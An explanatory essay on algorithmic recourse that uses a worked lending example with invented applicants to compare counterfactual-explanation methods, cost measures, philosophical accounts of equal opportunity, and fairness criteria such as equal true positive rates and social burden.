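# Fair opportunity in algorithmic recourse: what counterfactual explanations owe to different groups

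## Rejections, counterfactual explanations and recourse

Algorithmic recourse is a rejected person's ability to obtain a favourable decision from an automated system by changing things they can act on. The subject comes up wherever a statistical model is used to decide who gets loans, jobs, insurance or public services. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, start from two questions a rejected applicant will naturally ask: why they were rejected and what would get them accepted next time.

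A common way to answer a rejected applicant is with a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input values would have had to differ for the model to give the favourable outcome. For example, a lender might write that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Fair opportunity requires that all individuals and groups have a fair chance to change an adverse outcome. A lender can fail to meet this requirement even when its decisions look fair.

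### The nearest counterfactual

A binary classifier has two possible outputs, here accept and reject. Typically it computes a score $f(x)$ from a person's features $x$ and accepts when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Maya, an invented applicant, is 40, earns £30,000 a year, owes £6,000 on credit cards and has a credit history of two years, because she moved to the country two years ago. Her bank's score rises by one point for every £1,000 of income and by four points for every year of credit history. It falls by two points for every £1,000 of card debt and by one point for every year of age. Maya's score is 48 and the threshold is 60, so the bank rejects her.

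Real classifiers are rarely this simple, and a bank may be unable to explain one to a customer even if it wants to. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way round the difficulty. A customer can do without an account of the model's insides, they argued, if the bank states what would have had to differ. Their definition holds every unmentioned variable constant, and among the many true statements of this kind they preferred the one that alters the least. Finding it is an optimisation problem:

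$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge \tau$$

Here $x'$ is the altered applicant and $d$ is a measure of distance. In practice they chose a target score $y'$, minimised $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, and raised $\lambda$ until $f(x')$ was close enough to $y'$. Most later methods have kept the idea. According to Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, the many programs that generate counterfactuals differ in how they formalise "closest".

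So a lot hangs on $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the changes in the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose the deviations at Maya's bank are 6 years for credit history, 12 years for age, £8,000 for income and £3,000 for debt. Maya is 12 points short. Three more years of credit history would close the gap, at a distance of 3/6 = 0.5, and so would being 12 years younger, at a distance of 12/12 = 1. Closing it by changing only her income or only her debt would require a greater distance.

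The nearest counterfactual is therefore that Maya would have had her loan with a five-year credit history, and the next best single change is that she would have had it at 28. Both statements are true, but neither is advice, because she cannot grow younger or have opened her first account three years earlier. She can wait, but each year adds four points for history and takes one away for age, so she needs four years rather than the three that the explanation suggests. After three years she would have 57 points and the bank would reject her again. The optimisation lengthened her history while holding her age fixed, which is impossible in life. Karimi and colleagues make the general point that an explanation requires only the link between the model's inputs and its output, while sound advice also requires the causal links among the inputs.

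Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on law-school records to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have brought each student to the average prediction. For the Black students, the counterfactuals changed their race. With a plain squared distance, the search also produced impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 and minus 1.6. Scaling each feature by its spread fixed the grade averages, but the counterfactuals still changed race. One Black student with an average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 would have needed an average of 3.4, a score of 33.4 and to be white. This is useless as guidance for the student, who cannot change race, but it is valuable evidence that the model's predictions depend on race, and Wachter and colleagues treat it that way. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does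 not prove race irrelevant.

### From explanation to recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, began from what the person can do. By recourse they mean that someone can get the outcome they want while the model itself stays as it is, and they look for it by solving a different problem:

$$\min_{a} \; \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) \ge \tau, \quad a \in A(x)$$

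The unknown is now an action $a$, a specified set of changes to the person's features. The feasible set $A(x)$ contains the actions open to this particular person. Immutable features such as age cannot change, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The cost function measures effort, and it is zero when the person does nothing and never decreases when they do more.

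Feasible sets of this kind are now common. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) still searches for the smallest change that crosses the threshold, but holds protected traits fixed. *ElliCE* (2026) adds features that can change in only one direction, such as education level, which cannot fall.

For Maya, $A(x)$ rules out changes to age and credit history. Suppose also that her trade pays at most £36,000. She can gain up to 6 points from higher pay and up to 12 from clearing her debt. If cost is measured by the same distance as before, her lowest-cost action is to raise her pay to £36,000 and repay £3,000, at a cost of 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. That is 3.5 times the distance to the nearest counterfactual. If the bank raised its threshold to 70, she would be 22 points short and could gain only 18, so no action would work and she would have no recourse.

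A search for the nearest counterfactual cannot prove that a person has no recourse. Even if it returns "be younger", a change the person could make might also have worked. For linear classifiers, the method of Ustun and colleagues either finds the easiest feasible action or proves that none exists. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) extends this check to any type of model by constructing the set of points a person can reach and querying the model's prediction on them.

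Cost is the less certain part of the problem. Distance is usually symmetrical, but effort is not, since spending money is easier than saving it, as Karimi and colleagues note. Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population. In one version, a cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Another version assigns higher costs to progress near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the share of people above you and costs about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs about 0.11. By default, both versions treat a percentile of income as being as hard to gain as a percentile of any other feature. This is a simplification made for convenience, and Ustun and colleagues suggest that experts in the relevant field correct it.

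*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) states a further assumption, that the classifier must be the same one when the applicant returns. Maya may need two years to repay £3,000, and the classifier could change in that time.

### What makes a counterfactual good

Researchers judge counterfactuals by a fairly settled list of criteria. Validity means that the classifier would accept the altered person. Proximity means that the altered person is close to the original, by a distance measure the designer chooses. Sparsity means that few features change, on the theory that short explanations are easier to follow. Plausibility means that the altered person resembles people in the data, so a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4 is implausible. Actionability means that the original person could make the changes. Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals,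 which should differ enough to offer a choice.

Verma and colleagues show that designers build several of these into the search by adding a penalty or constraint for each. The case for offering diverse counterfactuals goes back to Wachter and colleagues, who pointed out that a single counterfactual may depend on a fact the person cannot change, even when a change they could make would also have reversed the decision.

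Here is how some candidates for Maya compare, at the original threshold of 60.

| Changed values | Score | Distance | Features changed | Can Maya do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history of 5 years | 60 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Age 28 | 60 | 1.0 | 1 | No |
| Income £40,000 | 58 (not valid) | 1.25 | 1 | No, above her trade's ceiling |
| Income £42,000 | 60 | 1.5 | 1 | No, above her trade's ceiling |
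| Income £36,000 and debt £3,000 | 60 | 1.75 | 2 | Yes |
| No debt | 60 | 2.0 | 1 | Yes |

The two rows Maya can use are the two furthest away. If a bank sent her the three nearest valid counterfactuals, they would be varied, covering history, age and income, but she couldn't use any of them. One of the two usable rows is closer and the other is sparser, so the two criteria rank them differently. Maya may well have her own view on whether asking for a raise is easier than finding another £3,000.

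Plausibility and actionability are easily confused. Karimi and colleagues distinguish them with the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is denied a US visa to attend a conference. Students with the same field and record who were born elsewhere do get visas, so a counterfactual that changes his birthplace is plausible, but he cannot act on it. The paper also describes features that can change without the person changing them directly, such as a credit score, which improves when the person pays debts on time. An applicant told to raise their credit score still has to work out how to do it.

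Evaluations rely on the criteria that are easiest to compute. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for comparing methods, lists validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as the key properties to measure, but not actionability or diversity. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated measures with 167 participants' ratings of 85 counterfactuals. Only the trust score, which compares how near the altered case lies to its new class and to the alternatives, correlated with overall quality across all the explanations, at 0.31. The correlations for the other six measures were between -0.1 and 0.1.

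Preferences also varied with the subject. Participants preferred few, small changes in explanations of whether a mushroom was edible, but fuller explanations of obesity levels. A low distance and a short list of changes are therefore weak evidence that Maya would find the advice good. The study doesn't prove the measures useless, because none of the participants was reading about their own rejection and the study was large enough to detect only strong relationships.

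### Fair decisions and fair routes

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex, ethnicity, age or religion, that the law protects from discrimination. Work on fairness in machine learning has mostly compared decisions across such groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey the usual criteria. Statistical parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group, and equal true positive rates require it to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group. These criteria assess whether the classifier treats people properly given their features, whereas recourse concerns what people can do about the decisions of a given classifier.

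A classifier can pass the first test and fail the second. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) constructs a case with two groups whose incomes follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A bank gives a credit card to everyone above zero, and those are exactly the people who ought to have one, so half of each group gets the card and the bank makes no mistakes. Yet rejected members of the group with the narrower spread are on average 0.8 below the threshold, while those in the other group are on average 1.6 below it and so need twice the raise to qualify.

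Something similar can happen between two people with the same score. Tom is also 40 and also earns £30,000, but he has lived in the country all his life. He has a seven-year credit history and £16,000 of card debt, which give him 48 points, the same as Maya. The threshold is 70, so the bank rejects them both. Tom can reach it by repaying £11,000, though that may be hard, while Maya cannot reach it because she is a recent arrival with little debt to clear.

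Removing a protected trait from a model does not ensure that recourse is equally difficult for different groups. Ustun and colleagues trained a credit classifier on German data without gender and found that the cost of recourse could still differ between men and women who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. They also trained one classifier on a full sample of borrowers and a second on the same sample without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. Excluding young adults from the training data raised their median cost of recourse from 0.14 to 0.66, which means that the typical young adult would have had to move some feature by 66 percentiles to be approved.

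The method that generates the explanations can add a disparity of its own. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) imagine two people with similar finances who are rejected by the same model. One is told that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score, with no mention of salary.

Their remedy is to generate counterfactuals with fairness as an explicit goal. Everyone, whatever their group, should have a fair chance to improve their outcome through the counterfactuals, and every group should have a diverse set to choose from, so that none depends on a single action that is hard to carry out. The proposal is attractive partly because it changes only the advice and not the classifier. But Maya and Tom start from different places, and at a threshold of 70 no advice can get Maya the loan, so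 it is unclear whether a good set of counterfactuals can give every group a fair chance.

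## What a fair chance to change a decision means

Ezzeddine and colleagues list fair opportunity as one of four aims for the counterfactuals they generate. The paper gives formulas for comparing how many members of each group could obtain recourse by following this advice, and how many actions work for each group. It gives no formula for "a fair chance to improve their outcomes", which could mean at least four different things.

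### Four readings of a fair chance

At the original threshold of 60, Maya and Tom could each get the loan by repaying £6,000 of card debt, which scores 2.0 on the distance measure for both of them. But suppose Tom's parents will give him the money, while Maya would have to give up her flat and live in a cousin's spare room for eleven months to save it.

On the least demanding reading, a fair chance means that the bank tells each applicant about an action that would change its decision. A stricter reading requires that each applicant have an action that would change the decision and that they could actually carry out. One could also require that these actions be about equally difficult for Maya and Tom, or that the two applicants be about equally likely to end up with a loan.

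| A fair chance means | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Being told a route | Yes, if the bank writes to both | No, there is none to tell Maya |
| Having a route | Yes | No, only Tom has one |
| Comparable difficulty | Yes by distance, no by effort | No |
| Comparable likelihood of success | Doubtful | No |

The last row is doubtful because ordinary bad luck could disrupt Maya's plan during its eleven months. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) cites a Federal Reserve report finding that 46% of American adults could not meet a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. One such bill could force Maya to use her credit card again. She might still match Tom's chance of success by putting up with more, in which case they would have equal chances despite unequal effort.

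Ezzeddine and colleagues use more than one of these readings. They define group fairness partly as recourse that is similarly difficult for all protected groups. But their formulas count an action as successful if the classifier would accept the person afterwards, whether or not the person ever takes it. A group can therefore score well even if few of its members will complete the actions available to them.

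### What the doctrines of equal opportunity require

Choosing among the readings is a moral question, closely related to the one philosophers have long debated as equality of opportunity. (The classification criterion often called "equal opportunity", equal true positive rates, is much narrower.) In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) find two principles in this tradition: contests for desirable positions should be fair, and people's chances over a lifetime should not depend on morally arbitrary facts about them. Recourse involves both, since a second application is a contest and applicants can use the months before it to build qualifications.

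Formal equality of opportunity covers only the contest for positions, which must be open to everyone and decided on relevant qualifications alone. Arif Khan and colleagues illustrate its limits with the philosopher Bernard Williams's imaginary warrior society, where any child may compete to become a warrior but only the children of warriors have the training to win. A bank meets this standard if it scores Maya and Tom on the same relevant features, explains its decision to both and accepts whichever of them comes back with 60 points. Tom's gift doesn't violate the standard, and a threshold of 70 that leaves Maya with no effective action doesn't either, as long as credit history bears on repayment.

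The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin describes a stronger version, "formal-plus", for tests that underestimate some groups. If newcomers repay more reliably than their scores predict, because their files leave out years of paying bills abroad, formal-plus equality would give Maya extra points to make the prediction more accurate. On this view, her complaint is that 48 is the wrong score, and she would still have that complaint even if she could easily reach 60.

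In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or luck. He thought they would refuse to let accidents of birth decide who prospers. His principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, wherever they start in society. If Maya and Tom are equally able to manage a loan and willing to work for one, his parents' money should not make him more likely to get it. Rawls's principle comes closest to comparable likelihood of success.

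The principle is hard to turn into instructions for a bank, however. Rawls meant his principles to regulate basic institutions, and he warned that intuitions about distributing goods to particular people may be a poor guide to designing a society. Arif Khan and colleagues adapt the principle to single decisions with an example about university admissions. Alice and Bob score at the same percentile within their own groups, but Alice's group has had worse schooling. A Rawlsian would admit both and also give Alice tutoring and a scholarship, because she would otherwise have to work harder than Bob to do as well. A lender's equivalent might be to refinance Maya's card debt at a low rate and keep the threshold at 60.

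Luck egalitarians go further and hold that outcomes should reflect people's choices, with no effect from circumstances they did not choose. The economist John Roemer made this workable by sorting people into "types" with the same circumstances and measuring each person's effort by rank within the type. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, write the difference between Rawls and Roemer as two conditions on a policy $\phi$:

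$$\text{Rawls:}\quad F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c, e) = F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c', e)$$

$$\text{Roemer:}\quad F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c, \pi) = F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c', \pi)$$

Here $F^{\phi}$ is the distribution of results under the policy, and $c$ and $c'$ are any two circumstances. $e$ is an amount of effort, which includes everything a person can fairly be held responsible for, and $\pi$ is a person's rank in the effort distribution of their type. In their example, effort is years of education and circumstance is gender. Alice and Bob each have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian condition gives Alice the same prospects as Bob. Roemer's condition gives her the same prospects as Ben, since each ranks first within their gender. It may also give Bob worse prospects than Alice.

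When applied to recourse, Roemer's condition can reverse the bank's ranking of two applicants. Suppose that rejected applicants with family money typically repay £6,000 of debt in a year, and those without it typically repay £1,000. Tom, who has family money, repays £6,000, which is typical for his type. Maya, who has none, repays £3,000, well above what is typical for hers. On this view Maya has made the greater effort and should have the better prospects, although the bank scores Tom higher.

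Heidari and colleagues used the two conditions to classify existing fairness criteria for machine learning. For example, they count equal error rates as Rawlsian if everyone with the same true outcome is equally accountable for it. Arif Khan and colleagues accept Heidari's account of Roemer but reject the Rawlsian mappings, because they argue that a doctrine about whole lives cannot be used to test a single decision. They also deny that Rawls treats effort as an absolute quantity. If they are right, the same caution applies to recourse, since a bank could equalise the difficulty of getting its loans and still do little for people's chances over a lifetime.

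Fishkin's own theory, in *Bottlenecks* (2014), is more about how opportunities are structured than how applicants are compared. A bottleneck is a narrow place that people must pass through to reach a wide range of opportunities. Fishkin would loosen the most severe ones by opening other ways through or around them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) draws on the book for a structural approach to equal opportunity in algorithmic decisions.

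A credit record can be a bottleneck of this kind. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes employers who screen out job applicants with imperfect credit, a practice that New York City restricts by law. A driving licence can also be one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended licences said they had lost their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another job.

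If other lenders use different criteria, one bank's preference for long credit histories does Maya limited harm. But if every lender uses the same score and employers consult it too, her two-year history counts against her almost everywhere. Letting newcomers prove their reliability in another way, such as with a record of rent payments, would then help her more than making her costs exactly match Tom's. Fishkin's theory most strongly supports having a route, and preferably several.

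### Is it unfair to need more effort?

Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, ask readers to imagine two pupils, Anne and Dawn, whom an algorithm turns down for a gifted programme. Anne's score is just below the cut-off and Dawn's is far below it, probably because of a socioeconomic difference between them. Both improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, while Dawn applies three more times without success. Bell and colleagues call this unfair, relying on Roemer. Their argument needs four premises if it is to tell a lender or a school what to do:

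1. Some people need more effort than others to reverse a decision, because of circumstances that go with their group.
2. They are not responsible for those circumstances.
3. People who make the same effort should have the same prospects, whatever their unchosen circumstances.
4. Whoever makes the decision has some duty to reduce the difference.

Premise 1 is a matter of fact, and the German credit data in the previous section suggest that it is sometimes true. Responsibility is harder to settle. Nobody chooses their race or their parents' savings, but Maya may have chosen to emigrate and Tom may have chosen to spend £16,000 on his cards. Heidari and colleagues take no side on what people should be held responsible for, and note Roemer's proposal that societies decide this democratically. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) presents a different approach, quoting the legal theorist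 Catharine MacKinnon's view that equality should depend on a test of historical disadvantage. That would explain why a gap between racial groups matters more than a gap between cat owners and dog owners, but it would not show that every member of a disadvantaged group has the harder task.

Premise 3 assumes that we can tell effort from circumstance. In the 2021 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues doubt this and give the example of a child born into a circus family. The child has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard, the family responds with more training, and the child practises even harder. The child's skill comes from both luck and work, and no calculation can separate the two. The same is true of saving. Someone who has never had money left at the end of the month may put less effort into a repayment plan, partly because earlier plans failed.

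Ranking people within their type avoids having to separate effort from circumstance. But as Arif Khan and colleagues point out, it leaves no common scale for choosing between the best of one type and the best of another. The ranking also depends on how finely the types are drawn. Because effort and circumstance are entangled, anyone who puts a number on effort has already taken a moral position. Even so, the entanglement is a poor defence of unequal recourse. If poverty makes people try less as well as leaving them further from a favourable decision, a comparison of recourse costs will understate their disadvantage.

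The circus example also limits the argument, because Arif Khan and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with acrobats raising their children to be acrobats. They think fairness clearly requires a correction when someone's background helps or hinders them in almost every field, a concern close to Fishkin's worry about bottlenecks.

A lender might reject premise 4 and say that an applicant's background is not its concern. This objection has some force. Arif Khan and colleagues observe that banks, to stay in business, must lend to people who will repay rather than people who would have repaid in luckier circumstances. They treat loans as a case for mainly formal equality. They see a stronger case for considering background in university admissions, because a university place is itself a chance to build qualifications.

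But they also describe a snowball effect. A bank charges an applicant with poor credit an interest rate so high that the applicant defaults, and the default makes the next offer worse. The bank then treats the applicant as simply risky, even though lenders helped cause that risk. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes a similar pattern in employment as "discrimination laundering", in which employers may prefer better-trained workers even though they are forbidden to discriminate in training.

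The lender's defence works best for deciding who should get a loan today and does much less to justify unequal recourse. If two scoring rules predict repayment equally well, but one gives newcomers no way to change the decision, the bank has no prudential reason to choose that one. In an example from the 2021 paper, a law firm respects a real requirement without rewarding every advantage. It requires its paralegals to be certified, then draws lots among the certified applicants to decide whom to interview.

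### Does equal recourse lower the bar?

Critics object that equalising recourse "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged". In *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) reply that this assumes the bar is in the right place, when its position may itself be evidence of structural disadvantage. They add that equalising recourse changes how far rejected people are from the decision boundary, but does not necessarily change the decisions.

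The reply places the burden of proof correctly, but it does not show that any particular threshold is wrong. In the error-free credit-card bank invented by von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, rejected members of the group with the wider spread of incomes are on average twice as far from the threshold as those of the other group. To equalise those averages by moving only the wider-spread group's threshold, the bank would have to lower it from zero to about −3.6 and accept 96% of the group, when only half of them ought to have a card. The objection is sound in this case, because the original threshold was right by construction and equalising means lowering it a long way.

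So the objection depends on whether the threshold measures what it should and on how the decision-maker proposes to equalise. Tutoring for Alice or cheaper refinancing for Maya leaves the threshold unchanged, but setting a separate one for each group needs the further argument that the old threshold underestimated somebody.

### Equality or a sufficient minimum

All of this assumes that recourse is worth having. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is good in its own right because people live by long plans. Someone might train for a certificate to get a second job and save for a holiday in Hawaii. Such a plan makes sense only if the person can expect to recover when a step fails. When a lender refuses someone a car loan, that person may also lose the job they would have driven to and the income their family had budgeted for.

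Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that some goods are "robust", meaning that they deliver a benefit across a range of possible situations, not only in the actual one. A friend favours you now and would still do so if your luck changed. Similarly, a person who has recourse can reverse the harmful decision they face now and could reverse others if they arose. They can therefore plan, and they have reason to trust the institutions that decide about them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reach the same conclusion from Kant's account of dignity, which rests on the capacity to set one's own goals and direct one's own life.

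If this is what makes recourse valuable, telling people about a route is not enough and can even do harm. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only recourse is risky surgery. Recommending the surgery implies that people who decline it have themselves to blame for not becoming pilots. They propose an upper limit on the burden of recourse, above which the system would still disclose the least burdensome action but warn that it is probably too onerous to pursue. Counting how many people reach the limit would show where the problem needs structural reform. *From Explanation to Recommendation* takes its ethical standard for recourse from the capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are really able to do and be, so it too values having a route over being told about one.

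The appeal to agency and trust supports equality less clearly. Maya can plan her life if she knows of a route that she can manage and that is likely to stay open. Her plan is just as workable even though Tom has an easier route. Taken alone, the appeal supports a sufficient minimum for everyone. A similar idea appears in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, where Castro, O'Brien and Schwan use the philosopher Richard Arneson's definition of substantive equality of opportunity, which includes "sufficient opportunity" for all to develop the qualifications they need.

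Unlike a requirement of equal average cost, a guaranteed minimum for everyone also gives grounds to object when a lender equalises the averages by making one group worse off. The credit-card bank could equalise its two averages by raising the bar for the narrower group to about 1.4. It would then turn down more than nine in ten of that group instead of half, and nobody in either group would be better off.

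Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say they focus on the least well off. This is a third position, which holds that helping someone matters more the worse their situation is, whatever the size of the gap. They still care about distribution, and point out that recourse already exists and the rich have more of it. The rich can pay a lawyer to make a parking ticket disappear or use their connections to get a child into a prestigious university. Gupta and colleagues give a reason for comparing groups directly. A lender could offer one group a cheap course in money management and tell the other to double its net worth. Both groups would have recourse in name, but the second would stay shut out. A minimum standard that strictly limits how difficult recourse can be would also rule out this case, so the example does not by itself establish a right to equality.

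The case for equality is strongest when places are scarce. If Maya's bank lends to everyone who scores at least 60, how Tom reached that score does not affect whether she gets a loan. If it lends only to the hundred best applicants each month, every applicant whose parents clear a debt pushes the cut-off up, and changes that would have earned Maya a loan in January may not be enough by December. The bank therefore cannot guarantee her a minimum without considering the advantages of the people she is competing with.

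## How equal opportunity in classification relates to fair recourse

Equal opportunity, the best-known fairness criterion for classifiers, guarantees very little about recourse. A lender can treat its qualified applicants equally and still give its rejected applicants unequal chances of recourse. Gupta and colleagues treated the two kinds of fairness as separate and left it to others to study how they interact.

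### Equal true positive rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion for decisions that have a right answer, such as whether a borrower would repay. Let $Y = 1$ mean that a person would repay, $\hat{Y} = 1$ that the classifier accepts them, and $A$ their group. The criterion is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1)$$

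Equal opportunity requires groups to have the same true positive rate, the share of a group's qualified members whom the classifier accepts. If 1,000 women and 500 men would repay, and the bank lends to 800 of those women, it must lend to 400 of those men.

Equal opportunity covers only people who would repay, as Hardt and colleagues say, so a bank could turn away every future defaulter in one group and lend to half of them in another. Their stricter criterion, equalised odds, rules this out by also requiring equal false positive rates: the same share of future defaulters in each group must get the loan.

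Hardt and colleagues preferred equalized odds and equal opportunity to statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. Parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever repayment rates differ between groups. It also lets a bank choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the acceptance rates match. A perfect classifier has equal true positive rates because it accepts every qualified person. But a classifier that accepts nobody also has equal rates, since they are all zero. Hardt and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate classifier that meets the chosen criterion.

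All of these criteria depend only on each person's group, true outcome and decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they ignore the features behind the decision, but recourse depends on those features. An oblivious criterion can't distinguish between two banks with identical acceptance and error rates in every group, even if one bank's rejected applicants are just short of the threshold and the other's are far below it.

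### Equal rates with unequal distances

A hypothetical credit-card bank described by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which makes no classification errors, shows how large the difference can be. Its two groups of customers have incomes distributed as $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$, where the second number is the variance, and its threshold is zero. Both groups have a true positive rate of 1, a false positive rate of 0 and an acceptance rate of one half.

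A rejected customer with income $x$ needs a raise of $-x$. In a group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average raise needed is

$$\mathbb{E}[-X \mid X < 0] = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{t}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}\, dt = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

The integral is doubled because only half of the group is below zero. The two groups' standard deviations are 1 and 2, so their averages are 0.8 and 1.6. If the wider group had a standard deviation of 10, its rejected members would need an average raise of 8, but the bank's rates would all stay the same.

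The bank even passes a causal test called counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group. In the model behind the example, belonging to the wider group doubles a person's distance from the average income but never moves them to the other side of it. Switching someone's group therefore doubles or halves the raise they need without changing the decision. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the bank passes because it only says yes or no. If it gave each customer a probability of acceptance that fell with distance from the threshold, switching groups would change that probability.

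One response is a criterion for classifiers that covers rejected people directly. *Equal Improvability* (2022) requires that the same share of each group's rejected members be able to gain acceptance within a set limit on effort. If the limit in the credit-card example is a raise of 1, 68% of the narrower group's rejected members could get a card, but only 38% of the wider group's.

Equal average recourse cost does not imply equal opportunity either. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, describe two groups of equal size in which the classifier rejects 100 people from one and 1,000 from the other, at the same average recourse cost. Suppose that each group has 2,000 members, 1,000 of whom are qualified, and that half of the rejected people in each group are qualified. The true positive rates are then 0.95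 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

Barrainkua and colleagues capture this difference by averaging cost over the whole group, counting accepted people as zero. A group's expected cost is then its rejection rate times the mean cost for its rejected members. In the example, this gives 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 for one group and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for the other. They applied the formula to simulated data from von Kügelgen and colleagues, using a classifier trained by Gupta's method to equalise distances. The two groups' costs looked similar among rejected people, but one group's cost was clearly higher across all its members because the classifier rejected a larger share of them.

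So a lender has to decide whether to average over a whole group or only its rejected members, and it often cannot equalize both averages across groups. *Equal Improvability* proves this for measures that count who is within reach of acceptance under a limit on effort. The share of a whole group that is rejected but within reach equals the rejection rate times the share of rejected people within reach. If acceptance rates differ between groups, those two shares cannot both be equal across groups, unless nobody is within reach. In the last example, if half of the rejected people in each group are within reach, they make up 2.5% of one group and 25% of the other. A rejected person will care most about their own distance from acceptance, while a spokesman for the group has reason to care about how many people must cover that distance.

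### Social burden

Averaging over a whole group still mixes people the classifier rejected by mistake with people it rejected correctly. Barrainkua and colleagues separate them with a measure from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018), which studies people who change their features to suit a published rule. Creditworthy Americans, for example, open extra credit lines just to raise their scores. A lender can protect itself against gaming by raising its threshold, but honest applicants then have to meet the higher threshold too. Milli and colleagues call the expected cost to qualified people the social burden. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, the social burden rises if a lender predicts better by anticipating gaming than it could by ignoring it.

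The link to true positive rates takes one line. Let $Z$ be a person's recourse cost, which is zero if the classifier accepts them. Splitting the qualified members of group $s$ into accepted and rejected gives

$$B_s = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid s, Y=1] = \mathrm{TPR}_s \cdot 0 + (1 - \mathrm{TPR}_s)\, c_s = (1 - \mathrm{TPR}_s)\, c_s$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_s$ is the group's true positive rate and $c_s$ is the mean cost for its wrongly rejected members.

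Suppose that both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8, and that wrongly rejected people face an average recourse cost of 2 in the first group and 5 in the second. The average burden on qualified members is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in the first group and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 in the second. The lender meets Hardt's equal opportunity criterion exactly, yet qualified members of the second group bear two and a half times the burden.

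The lender could lower the higher burden to 0.4 by raising that group's true positive rate to 0.92, but this would violate Hardt's criterion. A wrongly rejected member of that group would also still face a recourse cost of 5, since two groups can have equal burdens even when one has fewer wrongful rejections and a higher recourse cost for each.

Maya's cost of 1.75 at the threshold of 60 would enter this calculation only if she would repay, which is hard to establish in practice because a bank that rejects her never finds out. Barrainkua and colleagues describe the ability to repay as latent and unobserved, and their experiments use datasets that record an outcome for everyone. Another problem is how to count people with no effective action. At a threshold of 70, Maya's cost has no finite value, and leaving her out of the average would understate the burden.

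The more important disagreement between social burden and mean recourse cost is about principle, namely whether a lender owes a fair chance to people it was right to reject. The credit-card bank makes no mistakes, so its social burden is zero in both groups and it is fair by that measure. It is unfair by mean recourse cost, because one group's rejected members need twice the raise that the other's do.

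It makes sense to single out wrongly rejected people because they already deserve the loan, and recourse makes them do extra work because of the lender's mistake. Barrainkua and colleagues call this a misallocation of responsibility. The natural remedy is a more accurate classifier, and advice is a poor substitute.

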